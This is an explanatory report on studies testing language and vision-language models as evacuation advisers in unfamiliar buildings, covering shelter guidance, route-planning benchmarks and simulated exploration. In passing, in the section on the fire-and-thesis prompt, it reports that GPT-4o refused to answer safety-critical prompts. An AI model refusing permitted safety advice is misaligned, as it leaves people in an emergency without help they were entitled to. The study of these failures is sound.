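# AI agents choosing evacuation routes and shelter rooms in unfamiliar buildings

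## The decision: leave, stay or move to another room

Researchers have begun to test whether AI models can tell people where to go in a building emergency. Some are language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer text with text. Others are vision-language models, which take both images and text and answer in text. Either kind can work as an agent, which repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action and receives the result. Unfamiliar buildings are the difficult case, and nearly every building is unfamiliar to a model on a visitor's phone or a rescue robot.

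Suppose an alarm sounds in an office on the third floor of a commercial block. Four visitors in the reception area ask an agent where to go. The agent has one camera picture and no floor plan. The picture shows a closed door marked "Meeting room", the start of a corridor, and part of a kitchenette through an open doorway.

The visitors have asked whether to leave the building or stay, which route to take to an exit if they leave, and which room to shelter in if they stay. The shelter room is the one the agent names as the safest place to gather people, and it may be the room they are already in. The decisions are connected, because people who set out for the stairs and meet smoke will also need a shelter room.

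### Why the hazard comes first

In a fire, the visitors should leave. *How to Plan for Workplace Emergencies and Evacuations* (2001), a booklet from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, advises evacuating at once to a place chosen beforehand and away from the building. It adds that evacuation may be the wrong response to a toxic gas release across town.

In a tornado, people should stay in the building and move to a lower level. OSHA's *Tornado Preparedness and Response* recommends a basement or storm cellar first. If neither is available, people should go to a small interior room or hallway on the lowest floor they can reach, keep away from doors, windows and outside walls, and stay in the middle of the room, because corners attract debris. OSHA also warns against auditoriums, cafeterias and gymnasiums with flat, wide-span roofs, so if the office block has a large canteen on the ground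 floor, it is a bad place to wait.

People may also be safer inside during an outdoor chemical release, but on a different floor than in a tornado. Emergency planners call this sheltering in place. OSHA's archived page *Shelter-in-Place* defines the term as taking refuge in an interior room, or one with few or no windows. Its examples are an explosion at an ammonia refrigeration plant across the street and a leaking chlorine tank car on the railway behind the workplace. The State of New Jersey's *Sheltering in Place* advises households to pick a windowless interior room above ground level, and to avoid the basement unless the emergency is a tornado. The Mississippi State Department of Health recommends a low interior room for a tornado but a room as high in the house as possible for a chemical event, because some vapours sink.

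The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's leaflet *Shelter-in-Place for Chemical Hazard* (2021) instructs people who stay to turn off furnaces, air conditioners and fans and, if possible, to tape over vents and the gaps around doors and windows. An interior room without windows is easier to seal.

Staying can still be the wrong choice in a chemical release. A second archived page titled *Shelter-in-Place*, which lists a 2002 Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of the choice, describes how each option can fail. People who evacuate at the wrong moment may be outdoors or in their cars when the contamination arrives. People who shelter can fare worse than evacuees if the room leaks, nobody tells them when to come out, or the release lasts a long time. To choose well, an agent would have to know how soon the gas will arrive, how long it will last and how airtight the room is.

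Guidance for an armed attacker is more limited. Texas Southern University's *Shelter in Place* includes active shooters among the situations in which people should find safety indoors and stay there until they get an all-clear or an order to evacuate. As one university's general instruction, it carries less weight than federal guidance on fires and tornadoes. It also leaves much undecided, because an attacker moves. *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a moving threat changes its path and that news of it reaches people incompletely and at different times. A room that was a sensible choice when the visitors asked may be in the attacker's path two minutes later.

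The agent in the reception area doesn't know what the hazard is, which matters most to the decision. Its picture shows a door, a corridor and a kitchenette, but not a tank car leaking behind the building or a tornado warning on the radio. OSHA recommends that a designated person in the business decide whether to evacuate, unless local officials decide first, and that employees know what each alarm means. An agent that has just arrived doesn't know about the hazard, who makes the decision or what the alarms mean unless somebody tells it.

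Two 2026 studies tested models on evacuation decisions, but neither tested the choice between leaving and staying. *Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026) described a fire to the models and asked for a direction, so the decision to leave was already made. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) sent a simulated robot into buildings during "an evacuation alarm" of unstated cause. The study removed every door to the outside, and the robot could answer only by naming a room.

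The robot's instructions gave four criteria for that room: hazards inside it, whether it is a corridor that should be kept clear, how many doorways people must cross to reach it, and whether a group has space to stand. Larger rooms score higher than smaller ones, and being a corridor lowers a room's score. For tornadoes, OSHA recommends a small interior room or a hallway, which is nearly the opposite. La Malfa and colleagues left the criteria unranked because, as they acknowledge, different evacuations call for different rooms. This is a sensible way to build a test that doesn't include a hazard, but a model could score perfectly on it and still send people to the wrong room in a storm.

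### What the agent sees and what it fills in

Even if the agent in the reception area knew what the hazard was, it would have to decide while seeing only part of the office, a condition called partial observability. The meeting room is unobserved space because the agent has neither looked into it nor received a reliable plan of it.

Now suppose the agent has seen only the sign on the meeting room door, but tells the visitors to wait in the room because it is large and has no windows. This advice lacks grounding. A choice or statement is grounded when it is based on what the agent observed rather than what it assumed. Here the agent has relied on a semantic prior, which is an expectation about a word or an object learned in training. The prior would be something like "meeting rooms are safe".

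Priors about rooms are often right, which makes it hard to notice when an agent is relying on them. In all four of the homes that La Malfa and colleagues used, the kitchen held at least one object from their list of hazards, such as a knife, a toaster or a spray bottle. An agent that avoided those kitchens because of the name would have looked careful. But the name can mislead, as when somebody has stacked tins of solvent in a meeting room, or the meeting room has a glass wall facing the storm. The agent may still base its advice on the name and give it in the same tone, so visitors can't tell that the advice is wrong.

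### Four states of knowledge

How much an agent has to infer depends on the information it starts with. Experiments by Han and colleagues and by La Malfa and colleagues together cover four situations.

The agent may have only a verbal description that it cannot check. The visitors might type that there is smoke behind them and a staircase sign to the left. Han and colleagues tested a version of this in which a model reads what lies to the front, back, left and right during a fire and picks one of the four directions. A harder variant adds that the person's important thesis materials are in the lab, which should not affect the route.

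An agent may have a complete map. Han and colleagues drew their maps as grids of characters, with S for the start, G for the goal, hash signs for obstacles and dots for free floor. They asked the model to draw a safe path on the grid and list its coordinates in order. Such a map hides nothing and the model doesn't have to interpret a picture, so if the path runs through a wall, the model either planned badly or mishandled the map.

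Han and colleagues made two maps with gaps, using the same grid with question marks in some of the cells. On one, a model can reach the goal without crossing an unknown cell. On the other, every route crosses at least one, and the researchers let the model either assume that unknown cells are passable and draw a path, or assume that they are blocked and state that no path exists. Both answers are logically sound, but the first may lead visitors to a locked door, while the second leaves them in the reception area.

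Finally, the agent may have to explore the building on the spot. In the simulation by La Malfa and colleagues, it receives a picture from where it stands, turns by 90 degrees, walks up to visible objects, passes through doorways and then names a room. Their benchmark, EMRD (Explore, Map, Remember, Decide), scores those four stages separately. This is the closest to the office case, except that the researchers helped the agent by telling it how many rooms the building had. They did this because agents in a pilot had counted a room they re-entered as a new one.

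A real emergency would mix these situations. A floor plan on the wall is a complete map until smoke fills a corridor, which the plan doesn't show. An agent might have that plan, a camera and four people talking at once. The experiments supply only one kind of knowledge at a time, which makes failures easier to trace, but they don't test what a model does when the camera image contradicts the plan.

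### What the building already provides

An alternative to using an agent is to rely on the arrangements workplaces have long used, which require no inference about unseen rooms. OSHA describes a fairly full set of them. It says employers should designate a primary and a secondary escape route, both clearly marked, well lit, unobstructed, wide enough for the people using them and unlikely to lead anyone into a further hazard. Employers should post any drawings they have of routes and exits on the wall where all employees can see them. They should also designate assembly areas outside, where somebody takes a head count and passes on the names and last known locations of anyone missing.

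Wardens do part of what an agent would do. OSHA suggests having roughly one for every 20 employees, available throughout working hours and trained in the complete layout of the workplace and the alternative routes. Unlike a visitor, a warden with this training already knows the building when the alarm sounds. These arrangements belong in an emergency action plan, which not every American employer is legally required to write. According to OSHA's *Emergency Preparedness and Response*, the plan is meant to organise what employers and workers do in an emergency, and a poorly prepared one may lead to a disorganised evacuation and injuries.

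Emergency lighting is for power failures. La Malfa and colleagues, who simulated a power cut, give 1 lux as the minimum that European, American and British codes set for escape routes. They assume an ordinary office has about 400 lux. One lux is dim, but it is meant to let people follow a marked route, which is much easier than finding one.

If visitors in a fire can see a lit exit sign and the route behind it is clear, an agent can do no better than tell them to follow the sign, and consulting the agent could delay them. An agent has more room to help when the marked route is blocked, the wardens have gone home for the evening, or the visitors cannot read the notice on the wall. OSHA asks employers to plan for people with disabilities and for people who do not speak English, and a model that can answer in the visitor's own language might help the second group.

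Whether an AI agent would help is unknown, because neither study compares its models with a sign, a posted plan or a warden. La Malfa and colleagues compare theirs with one another and with a random choice among the rooms that the agent entered. Their simulated agents could record 125 categories of object, including toasters, first-aid kits and teddy bears, but not exit signs or fire extinguishers. Leaving those out suits an experiment about judging rooms, but a good result would describe performance in a building without them.

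### Advisers and simulated evacuees

Much of the research on language models and evacuation is about a different topic, crowd simulation. In *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* (2026), language models play the occupants of a 3D replica of a real office. Each character receives an alert, which can describe anything from a slight possibility of fire to a fire that has already heavily affected the building. The character then evacuates, stays where it is, or panics and waits for help. A separate crowd-simulation algorithm moves those who evacuate to the nearest emergency exit.

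Ma and colleagues ran a similar simulation of pedestrians in a public plaza with an armed attacker. Each pedestrian has a personality profile, a memory and a private map of what it has seen. A program checks every route before the pedestrian takes it. Pedestrians escaped in 89.5% of cases when they knew of a usable exit, and in 1.05% of cases when they did not.

A simulated occupant who panics may be useful to a modeller, since a realistic crowd includes people who make poor choices, but an adviser that panics or repeats a typical visitor's mistake has failed. The plaza figures therefore don't measure how well a language model would direct a real person. Only studies of advising agents bear on whether anybody should follow an agent's directions. The line between the two kinds of agent is not perfectly sharp. Ma and colleagues cite work by Tao and others that combines a database of fire incidents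 with a vision-language model for emergency decision support, which belongs on the advising side.

It is not established whether any building uses an advising agent today or whether any company sells one. Han and colleagues worked with text, character maps and images, and they leave interactive and real-world navigation to future studies. They see current models as "assistive reasoning components" rather than autonomous decision makers. La Malfa and colleagues worked only in simulation, and they leave open whether such models are better suited to supporting human responders than to automation. Research papers would not necessarily mention a commercial product. Evidence of one would appear in product announcements, public tenders and news reports, and until someone searches those, deployment can't be ruled out.

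## Choosing a route from a description or an incomplete map

The simplest way to test route choice is to describe a fire in words and ask a model which way to go. Han and colleagues did this in one of their six tasks. Two others used maps drawn with text characters, one used written walking directions, and two used short series of photographs from a walk.

Five models were tested on the written tasks and the map tasks: GPT-5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google, and Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta. They came out in 2024 and 2025 and all have successors, so their scores are out of date. The results still show mistakes that a model can make, but only a new test could show whether 2026 models make the same ones.

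The study exists in two versions. In the first, *Safety Not Found (404)*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) used seven tasks and concluded that language models were not ready for direct use in safety-critical robots. In the published version, they moved the seventh task into a supplementary experiment and gave more space to the kinds of failure. The versions also differ in a few details that affect how far to trust the numbers.

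### A fire and a thesis

On the easy fire prompt, which offers four directions and doesn't mention a thesis, all five models chose the exit in every one of 100 runs.

The hard prompt puts a graduate student in a burning laboratory the day before a thesis is due, with important thesis materials elsewhere in the building. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash still chose the exit in all 100 runs, and GPT-4o did in 98. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit in 67 runs, sent the student to the professor's office to fetch the materials in 32, and sent the student to a server room in one. Llama-3-8b chose the exit in 46 runs.

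Gemini 2.5 Flash could evidently pick an exit out of four options, since it did so 100 times on the easy prompt. On the hard prompt, it prioritized getting out less consistently. The hard prompt has different documents, a deadline and a more dramatic setting, so the 33-point drop can be attributed only to these differences together, not to any single phrase.

The prompt may well have led the model to make this mistake. A student who brings up a thesis during a fire seems to want help with it, and a model that has learned to serve the user's stated goals will try to help. The answer is still wrong, because people in real emergencies do mention laptops, passports and pets, and an adviser has to tell them to leave anyway. The study did not include a harder case, in which a colleague has not come out of the building. That could be a reason to do something other than walk to the exit, even if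 it is only telling the fire service.

Han and colleagues included the server room among the answer choices, although the scenario never mentions it, to see whether a model would pick a place with no support in the description. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in one run, which they describe as hallucinated reasoning. Choosing a room from a list the researchers supplied is a milder fault than inventing one, and a visitor who types a question into a phone supplies no such list. The 32 runs that ended in the professor's office are more serious because there are more of them and because real people will mention the things they want to save.

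In their first version, Han and colleagues also listed GPT-5 among the models that sent people towards the server room. But their score table gives GPT-5 100% on both fire prompts, and the published version attributes the error to Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. They also report that GPT-4o refused to answer safety-critical prompts. It scored 98% on the hard fire prompt, so it can have refused that prompt at most twice, unless they counted refusals as correct.

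The comparison between the two Gemini models supports one of the study's main claims, that a newer model is not always safer. Han and colleagues suggest that later training may have eroded safe behaviour that the earlier model had learned, but they did not test this. The newer model was better at spatial reasoning, far outperforming the older one on nearly every map and on the harder walking directions, but it was worse at putting safety first, at least on this prompt. Anyone who switched to the newer model because of its map scores would have made the fire advice worse.

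The researchers repeated the same prompt 100 times to measure consistency. So GPT-5's perfect score means that it answered one question correctly 100 times, which doesn't show how well it would answer other questions about fires.

The scores also depend on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the models' answers. They set temperature and top-p, the two usual controls on randomness, to 1. With lower settings, which a company deploying an adviser could use, Gemini 2.5 Flash would probably have chosen the exit more often, because the exit was its most common answer. But lower settings make a model repeat its most common answer even when that answer is wrong. If most of Llama-3-8b's wrong choices were the same option, lower settings could have made it wrong every time.

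### Tracing a route on a full map

A model with a map has to work out a path to the exit, not just identify it. Han and colleagues drew three complete maps of rising difficulty and checked each answer against five rules. The path must run from the start to the goal, and it must avoid obstacles. Each step must go one cell up, down, left or right. The model must copy the map without changing its size, symbols or spacing, and the path drawn on the map must match the list of coordinates in the right order.

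An answer that broke any rule failed, so a model that found a good route but dropped a column while redrawing the map scored the same as one whose route went through a wall. Path length did not affect the score, so a route that wandered over half the building could pass, although length would matter a great deal in a fire.

| Success rate, % | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8b |
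|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete map, easy | 100 | 66 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Complete map, normal | 100 | 93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete map, hard | 100 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown cells, avoidable | 100 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown cells, unavoidable | 93 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walking directions, easy | 98 | 98 | 99 | 94 | 7 |
| Walking directions, normal | 82 | 100 | 72 | 66 | 12 |
| Walking directions, hard | 100 | 100 | 42 | 53 | 51 |

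GPT-4o did well on the easy map and Gemini 2.0 Flash got a perfect score, but both failed every run on the other two maps. Their paths often stopped partway, so strict formatting rules don't explain all of the failures. Llama-3-8b often didn't reproduce the map and scattered stray symbols over it. Testing a model only on a small, simple floor plan can therefore miss failures that appear in buildings with just a few more walls.

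The map scores most likely come from 30 runs per map, although the published version gives 100, so their margin of error is wider than the published one. Han and colleagues reported 30 runs in their first version, with scores such as 66.7%, 73.3% and 56.7%, and the published 66, 73 and 56 are the same figures without their decimals. They also describe GPT-5's 7% failure rate on the last map as two failures, which would be 7% of 30 runs but 2% of 100. The fire scores don't have this problem, because a result of 1% requires at least 100 runs.

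### One unknown cell

Buildings rarely come with a complete, current map, so the maps with question marks are closer to what an agent would have. The much simplified map below is invented and uses the same symbols as the study's maps.

```
S  .  #
#  ?  .
#  G  .
```

Rows are numbered from the top and columns from the left. The person starts at row 1, column 1, and can step right to row 1, column 2. From there, the only way on is down into the unknown cell at row 2, column 2. The goal is below that cell.

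On this map, Han and colleagues would accept either the route (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (3,2) or a report that no path exists if the unknown cell is blocked. Changing the wall in the top right corner to free floor would produce the other kind of map, where a detour down the right-hand side avoids the unknown cell.

The two accepted answers can't both be the best advice in a given fire. Say the people have a chance *s* of surviving if they stay where they are. The unknown cell is open with probability *p*, and if it is, they get out safely. If they find it shut and have to turn back, their chance of surviving is *r*, which will usually be lower than *s* because they have lost time and perhaps walked into smoke. Going gives them a total chance of *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. They should go if that is greater than *s*, which works out as

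*p* > (*s* − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.3 and staying gives a 50% chance, going is better if the cell is more than 29% likely to be open. If the room has a fire door and the fire service is already in the building, so that staying gives a 90% chance, the cell would have to be more than 86% likely to be open. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how much the right choice depends on the fire, the room and the door, none of which is on the map.

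A good human adviser would probably go beyond both accepted answers by telling people that the way out runs through a door she hasn't seen, and what to do if it is locked. Better still, she would ask whether anyone can see the door from where they are standing. None of the five scoring rules gives credit for such an answer. That is fair for a test of reasoning on a grid, but an answer scored as correct may be poor advice in a real building.

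On the map where every route crossed an unknown cell, GPT-5 scored 93% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 56%. The scoring accepted either a route through the unknown cell or a report that no path existed. GPT-5 reported no path in only 27% of runs, so it must have sent the person through the unknown cell in about two thirds of runs. On the map with a detour, which added only a few steps, it stated in every run that it would treat unknown cells as impassable. Han and colleagues call this a safety-first bias, but GPT-5 usually dropped the assumption when it would have left no route to offer. Two visitors with the same floor plan could therefore have asked the same question and received opposite instructions.

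The failures that the researchers describe for GPT-5 were diagonal moves. In the small grid above, a diagonal step from row 1, column 2 to row 2, column 3 appears to lead around the unknown cell and on to the goal over free floor, but it passes through the point where a wall meets the unknown cell, and a building has no gap there. A robot following this path would hit the corner. A person might notice that the instruction made no sense, but only after reaching the wall. Gemini 2.5 Flash made cruder mistakes on this map, crossing obstacles and failing to keep the map intact, although on the map with a detour it had made the same cautious assumption as GPT-5 in 97% of runs.

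### Which way is left?

To turn a route on a grid into directions for a person, an adviser must know which way the person is facing, because the meaning of "turn left" depends on it. In Han and colleagues' walking-directions task, a character starts out facing north and makes a series of turns, and the model names the direction the character is facing at the end. For example, a character who turns right, makes a U-turn and then turns left faces east, then west and finally south. The hard version adds a distraction, such as a remark that the character was about to turn left at a junction but accidentally went straight on.

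Gemini 2.5 Flash made almost no mistakes at any level. GPT-5 scored 82% on the normal version and 100% on the hard one, so the labels don't match the difficulty well for that model. Llama-3-8b scored 7% on the easiest version, which has only one turn. Guessing among the four compass directions would score about 25%, so it was getting the turn wrong systematically.

The models did much worse with pictures. The researchers collected 100 short walks, half of them indoors, and took five frames from each. Four of the original models and eight open-weight vision-language models, whose parameters anyone can download, had to say whether the walker turned left or right. Scores ranged from 37% to 64%, and only GPT-5, the top scorer, did clearly better than the 50% expected by chance. The models tended to answer "right" whichever way the camera had turned.

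Han and colleagues suggest that models may favour "right" because the word also means "correct" and sounds agreeable. In the first version of their paper, they called this idea casual speculation, which seems more accurate. Asking the models to answer "clockwise" or "anticlockwise" instead would be an easy way to check. Whatever the cause, a model with this bias gives the correct direction only about half the time, and it sounds just as sure when it is wrong.

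In a related task, one frame was missing and the model had to choose it from two candidates. GPT-5 scored 92%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 68% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 12%. These results deserve less weight because, according to the first version of the paper, the correct frame was always labeled (b), and the published version has the same scores. A bias toward the first or second option could therefore greatly lower or raise a model's score, regardless of what the images showed. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored so far below the 50% expected from guessing that a bias toward the first option probably contributed.

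In the supplementary experiment, Han and colleagues gave GPT-4o and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, a photograph of a real building and an instruction to take a robot round to the back. The models had to work out the layout from the picture and draw a map with a route. Most of the drawings were plausible in part, but some lost the shape of the building, some routes ran through obstacles, and others never reached the back. Han and colleagues give no success rates for this experiment, so it is unclear how often the models fail in these ways.

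### When the adviser can see everything

The models may fail mainly because they have too little information, in which case a complete view would prevent most of the failures. A June 2026 benchmark offers a way to test this. A VLM acts as an emergency operator who directs civilians in a town to an exit. The operator receives an overhead picture of the town with the threats and exits marked in colour, plus a written list of their locations. The civilians are also VLMs, but they see only their immediate surroundings.

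The setting is outdoors, in streets and squares, so the results do not carry over directly to a building. They are still useful here because the operator does not have to explore or remember anything. Any failure to find a safe way out must come from reading the map, planning, or communicating the plan.

Three of the nine maps were easy and had three exits, about three steps away on average. The medium and hard maps had one exit each, six or seven steps away on the hard maps. Each condition ran for 100 episodes per map. A civilian could reach an exit, be harmed by meeting a threat, or still be walking around when time ran out.

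The designers compared two ways of giving directions. In individual messages, the operator told each civilian which neighbouring point to walk to next. In shared messages, the operator described the threats and the recommended exits to everybody at once, and the civilians worked out their own routes. Messages were limited to 250 characters.

Individual messages led to less harm than shared messages in every condition. With fixed threats on the easy maps, the gap was about 30 percentage points for both main models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-30B. Addressing people one by one doesn't fully explain the gap, because the operator who sent individual messages also knew where each civilian was, while the picture used for shared messages left the civilians out. Civilians who received individual messages also had an easier job, since they only had to follow a single step.

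Messages that reduced harm did not always save more people. On the hard maps, 52.4% of civilians ran out of time when Qwen sent them short individual messages, compared with 13.4% under one version of the shared messages, and the shared messages saved slightly more people. Longer individual messages, which first warned of nearby threats and named the nearest exit, reduced harm further but caused even more timeouts. People ran out of time partly because the operator would send someone from one point to another and then back again.

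A timeout is an acceptable fallback only as long as the danger stays where it is. The designers accept it because the person is unharmed when the simulation stops, but when they let the threats wander at random, harm rose in every condition. On the easy maps, the share of civilians harmed under Gemma's short individual messages rose from 15.7% to 45.6%. On the hard maps, most of the additional people harmed under short individual messages would otherwise have timed out. Looping had only wasted time when the threats stayed still, but now it kept people in the open until a threat reached them. Among the civilians harmed under Qwen's longer messages, the share of instructions that sent someone straight back rose from 6.4% to 45.7%.

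Fire and smoke also move, but they spread from room to room rather than wander. The benchmark doesn't simulate this spread, so it can't be used to estimate how much harm a delay would cause in a burning building. But it does give good reason not to count people who are still walking around as safe.

Giving the operator more information sometimes made results worse. In some runs it received a graph, an accurate written list of all the points and the neighbours of each. With fixed threats and Gemma's short individual messages, the operator saved 26.1 percentage points fewer civilians with the graph than with the picture, and harmed 18 points more. Adding the graph to the picture cut Gemma's rate of people saved by 27.7 points, with timeouts replacing nearly all of the lost rescues. With Qwen's short messages, adding it raised the share of people harmed by 31.1 points. Results clearly improved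 only with Qwen's longer messages.

So an accurate map is not enough, and adding a second accurate description of the same place can make an agent perform worse. This suggests testing the agent with the exact combination of floor plan, camera picture and text it will receive in the building. An agent that does well with the camera alone may not do well once the floor plan is added.

The designers also shuffled the numbers on the points to stop models from using their order as a shortcut. When neighbouring points had consecutive numbers, Qwen sent people along the number sequence in 63% to 74% of turns, compared with 4% to 7% after the shuffle. Following the numbers may often have been correct on the ordered maps, just as room 302 is usually next to room 301. But an agent that relied on this pattern could give wrong directions where an extension or renovation has broken the order, and people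 couldn't tell from the advice alone.

These results come from mid-sized open-weight models. The designers also ran GPT-5.4, which is newer and stronger than any model Han and colleagues tested, on one easy and one hard map with fixed threats, and it did much better. On the hard map with short individual messages, it saved 57.7% of civilians, while 2.3% were harmed and 40% ran out of time. With one of the shared versions, it saved 53%, while 16.7% were harmed and 30.3% ran out of time. The longer individual messages, which had made the smaller models loop, worked best for GPT-5.4, which saved 65.6% with them. Gemma, the best open-weight model on that map, had saved 41.7%.

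This is real progress and evidence that VLMs can give useful directions, but the result comes from only two maps, because running them cost about $400 and the full set would have cost about $10,800. GPT-5.4 was also not tested with a moving threat, the condition that most worsened the other models' results. The benchmark's civilians all behave alike and can't talk back, so none of them panicked, asked questions or ignored its directions.

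### What an ordinary program can do

Before a scenario entered the June benchmark, a conventional program confirmed that every civilian could reach an exit without passing through a threat's starting position. So in scenarios where the threats didn't move, the program had already found a safe route for every person GPT-5.4 left wandering.

The program used breadth-first search. It starts at one point, marks every unblocked neighbour, then marks their unblocked neighbours, and continues until it reaches an exit or has no cells left to mark. If it runs out of cells without reaching an exit, no route exists. The same method would solve all of the character maps, where Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mostly scored zero, and it moves diagonally only if the program allows diagonal moves. If a cell is marked with a question mark, the program can run twice, once with the cell open and once with it shut,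 and report both results.

This is a strong argument against asking a language model to plan a route on a map that a computer can already read. The model could instead identify the starting point from a visitor's message and put the finished route into plain directions. Ma and colleagues partly adopted this approach by having a program check the routes of their simulated pedestrians.

Dividing the work this way would not prevent two of the failures above. The search program plots a route to whatever destination the language model gives it, so if the model selects the professor's office because the student needs the thesis, the program will plot the shortest route there. To prevent this, people would have to fix the permitted destinations in advance so that nothing in a visitor's message could change them. The directions would also still be wrong if the model misjudged which way the visitor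 was facing.

The program also needs a map. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Evacuation Map Guided Navigation via Topological Alignment and VLM Reasoning*, propose using the evacuation map that many buildings already have. They argue that a rescue robot has no time to survey a building first, that exploring without a map is inefficient, and that the evacuation map already supplies the layout. This is a sensible start, but a printed map cannot show whether a door is currently locked, so the search program should mark that door as unknown on its grid.

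## Exploring the building and remembering what was seen

An agent without a floor plan has to map the building by moving through it. EMRD measures how well VLMs do this. It has two versions, which are different experiments. In the revised version, La Malfa and colleagues tested eleven models in 16 simulated buildings (four each of homes, offices, clinics and schools), each with four to six rooms.

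The three closed-weight models, which outsiders can use only through the maker's service, are Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The eight open-weight models are Gemma 4 31B, InternVL3.5 38B, GLM-4.6V, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 24B and three sizes of Qwen3-VL (8B, 32B and 235B).

An episode is one complete run, from the starting room to the final choice. The buildings have 80 rooms in total, and each model started once from every room under each of two memory conditions. Each model also repeated 16 of those runs and explored again in darkness, in smoke and with unreliable motion. That makes 512 episodes per model, but 432 for InternVL3.5, which could run under only one memory condition. The total was 5,552 episodes.

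### One run through an office

In an invented run that follows the researchers' rules, the robot starts in the reception of a four-room office. It has 40 actions, ten for each room. The first message gives the robot's position as (0, 0) and includes a picture covering a quarter of the view around it. The picture shows a desk, a chair and a doorway.

The model calls the room R1, labels it a reception and estimates where the desk and the chair stand, in metres from the starting point. It then writes a sentence about its plan and picks one of three actions: make a quarter turn, go to an object in the picture, or end the run by naming a shelter room. It identifies an object by type and position, such as the second chair from the left. Going to a doorway takes the robot into the next room.

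Under the instructions, a room counts as explored only after the agent has looked in all four directions. The agent should therefore turn four times, which brings the doorway back into view, and then go through it. Suppose the next picture shows a coffee machine, and the agent adds the room to its list as R2, a kitchenette. If it then tries to go to a chair that isn't in the picture, the move fails but still uses up an action. When three actions are left, the agent receives a message to finish, and it names a room, such as R3, and explains why.

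In one of the two memory conditions, the notes track, a program stores the map. At each step the model receives the stored map, the current picture and a short record of its last three steps, and it reports only what has changed. It doesn't see earlier pictures again. In the other condition, the full-history track, the model keeps the whole conversation, including every picture, but has no stored map. Every ten steps the researchers ask it, in a copy of the conversation, to write out everything it has seen. They then discard the copy so that the model can't use its answer as notes.

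An agent that already knew the building could enter every room and look in all four directions with 40% to 65% of the action budget. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the budget doesn't limit exploration. This comparison slightly overstates how generous the budget is, because an agent that doesn't know the building will take some wrong turns. But Gemini 4 Argon entered nearly every room with about 60% of its actions and no prior knowledge of the building.

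### What the simulation leaves out

The outside doors have been removed, so the agent can't find a way out by exploring. The hazardous objects don't move, so a room that was safe at the fifth step is still safe at the fiftieth. There are no people to find, although the agent's first instruction is to check that nobody is left inside.

Movement is also simpler than in a real building. The robot reaches any visible object in a single action, so crossing a school library takes no more steps than crossing a bathroom. The number of steps therefore cannot be converted into seconds, the measure that would matter in a fire.

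To save money, the researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and set it to low for Gemini 4 Argon. These closed-weight models might do better with full reasoning, although they would take longer to answer. Gemini 4 Argon explored best of the three, but part of its lead may come from being the only one allowed any reasoning.

### Following ten objects

Six of EMRD's 18 metrics are enough to track an agent's knowledge of a building. Room coverage is the share of rooms the agent enters, including its starting room. Object coverage is the share of the building's visible objects that the agent sees. An early stop is a run that the agent ends with rooms still unvisited, before the warning that few actions remain.

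The other three concern the map. Suppose a small flat has 20 visible objects and the agent sees 10 of them, which gives an object coverage of 50%. At some point it records seven of those 10 with the right type and in the right room, but by the end only five of the seven are still on its map.

- Map recall is the share of seen objects that are correct in the final map: 5 out of 10, or 50%.
- Retention is the share of correctly written objects that are still there at the end: 5 out of 7, or 71%.
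- Map precision is the share of the map's entries that are true. If the final map also lists one chair twice, puts a sink in the wrong room and includes a printer that doesn't exist, precision is 5 out of 8, or 63%.

This agent failed to retain half of the objects it saw: it never recorded three of them correctly, and it forgot two others. It ended up knowing only a quarter of all the objects in the flat, so recall means little without also measuring how much of the flat the agent saw.

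An object counts as seen once it fills 200 pixels, less than a thousandth of the image. In the researchers' test, Qwen3-VL 32B recognised only half of the objects that filled 200 to 400 pixels, compared with 85% of those above 6,400 pixels. So a model had never recognised some of the objects it failed to write down.

### Most models left rooms unvisited

On the notes track, the open-weight models entered 52% of the rooms and saw 39% of the objects. The buildings have five rooms on average, so in a typical episode a model visited its starting room and one or two others. The models reached every room in only 4% of episodes.

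The table covers the three closed-weight models and three of the open-weight ones. Each cell gives the notes-track figure first, then the full-history-track figure.

| % (notes / full history) | Rooms entered | Objects seen | Early stops | Budget used | Map recall | Map precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98 / 100 | 80 / 81 | 6 / 0 | 62 / 57 | 90 / 88 | 90 / 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 / 95 | 57 / 78 | 74 / 21 | 62 / 69 | 77 / 43 | 70 / 92 |
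| GPT-6 Sol | 70 / 93 | 59 / 76 | 74 / 10 | 65 / 77 | 64 / 59 | 68 / 85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62 / 67 | 48 / 51 | 88 / 89 | 58 / 48 | 65 / 49 | 61 / 75 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 51 / 63 | 38 / 47 | 96 / 69 | 37 / 54 | 59 / 28 | 69 / 74 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 41 / 52 | 31 / 40 | 1 / 10 | 95 / 91 | 49 / 22 | 26 / 55 |

With notes, Qwen3-VL 235B stopped early in 96% of its episodes and left almost two thirds of its action budget unused. Mistral Small rarely stopped early and used nearly all of its actions, but entered only 41% of the rooms. A rule against stopping early would therefore help Qwen3-VL 235B but not Mistral Small.

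Some wasted actions were impossible moves. On the notes track, 45% of Qwen3-VL 8B's attempts to go to an object failed because the object wasn't in the picture or the robot couldn't reach it, compared with 32% for Llama 4 Scout and 1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

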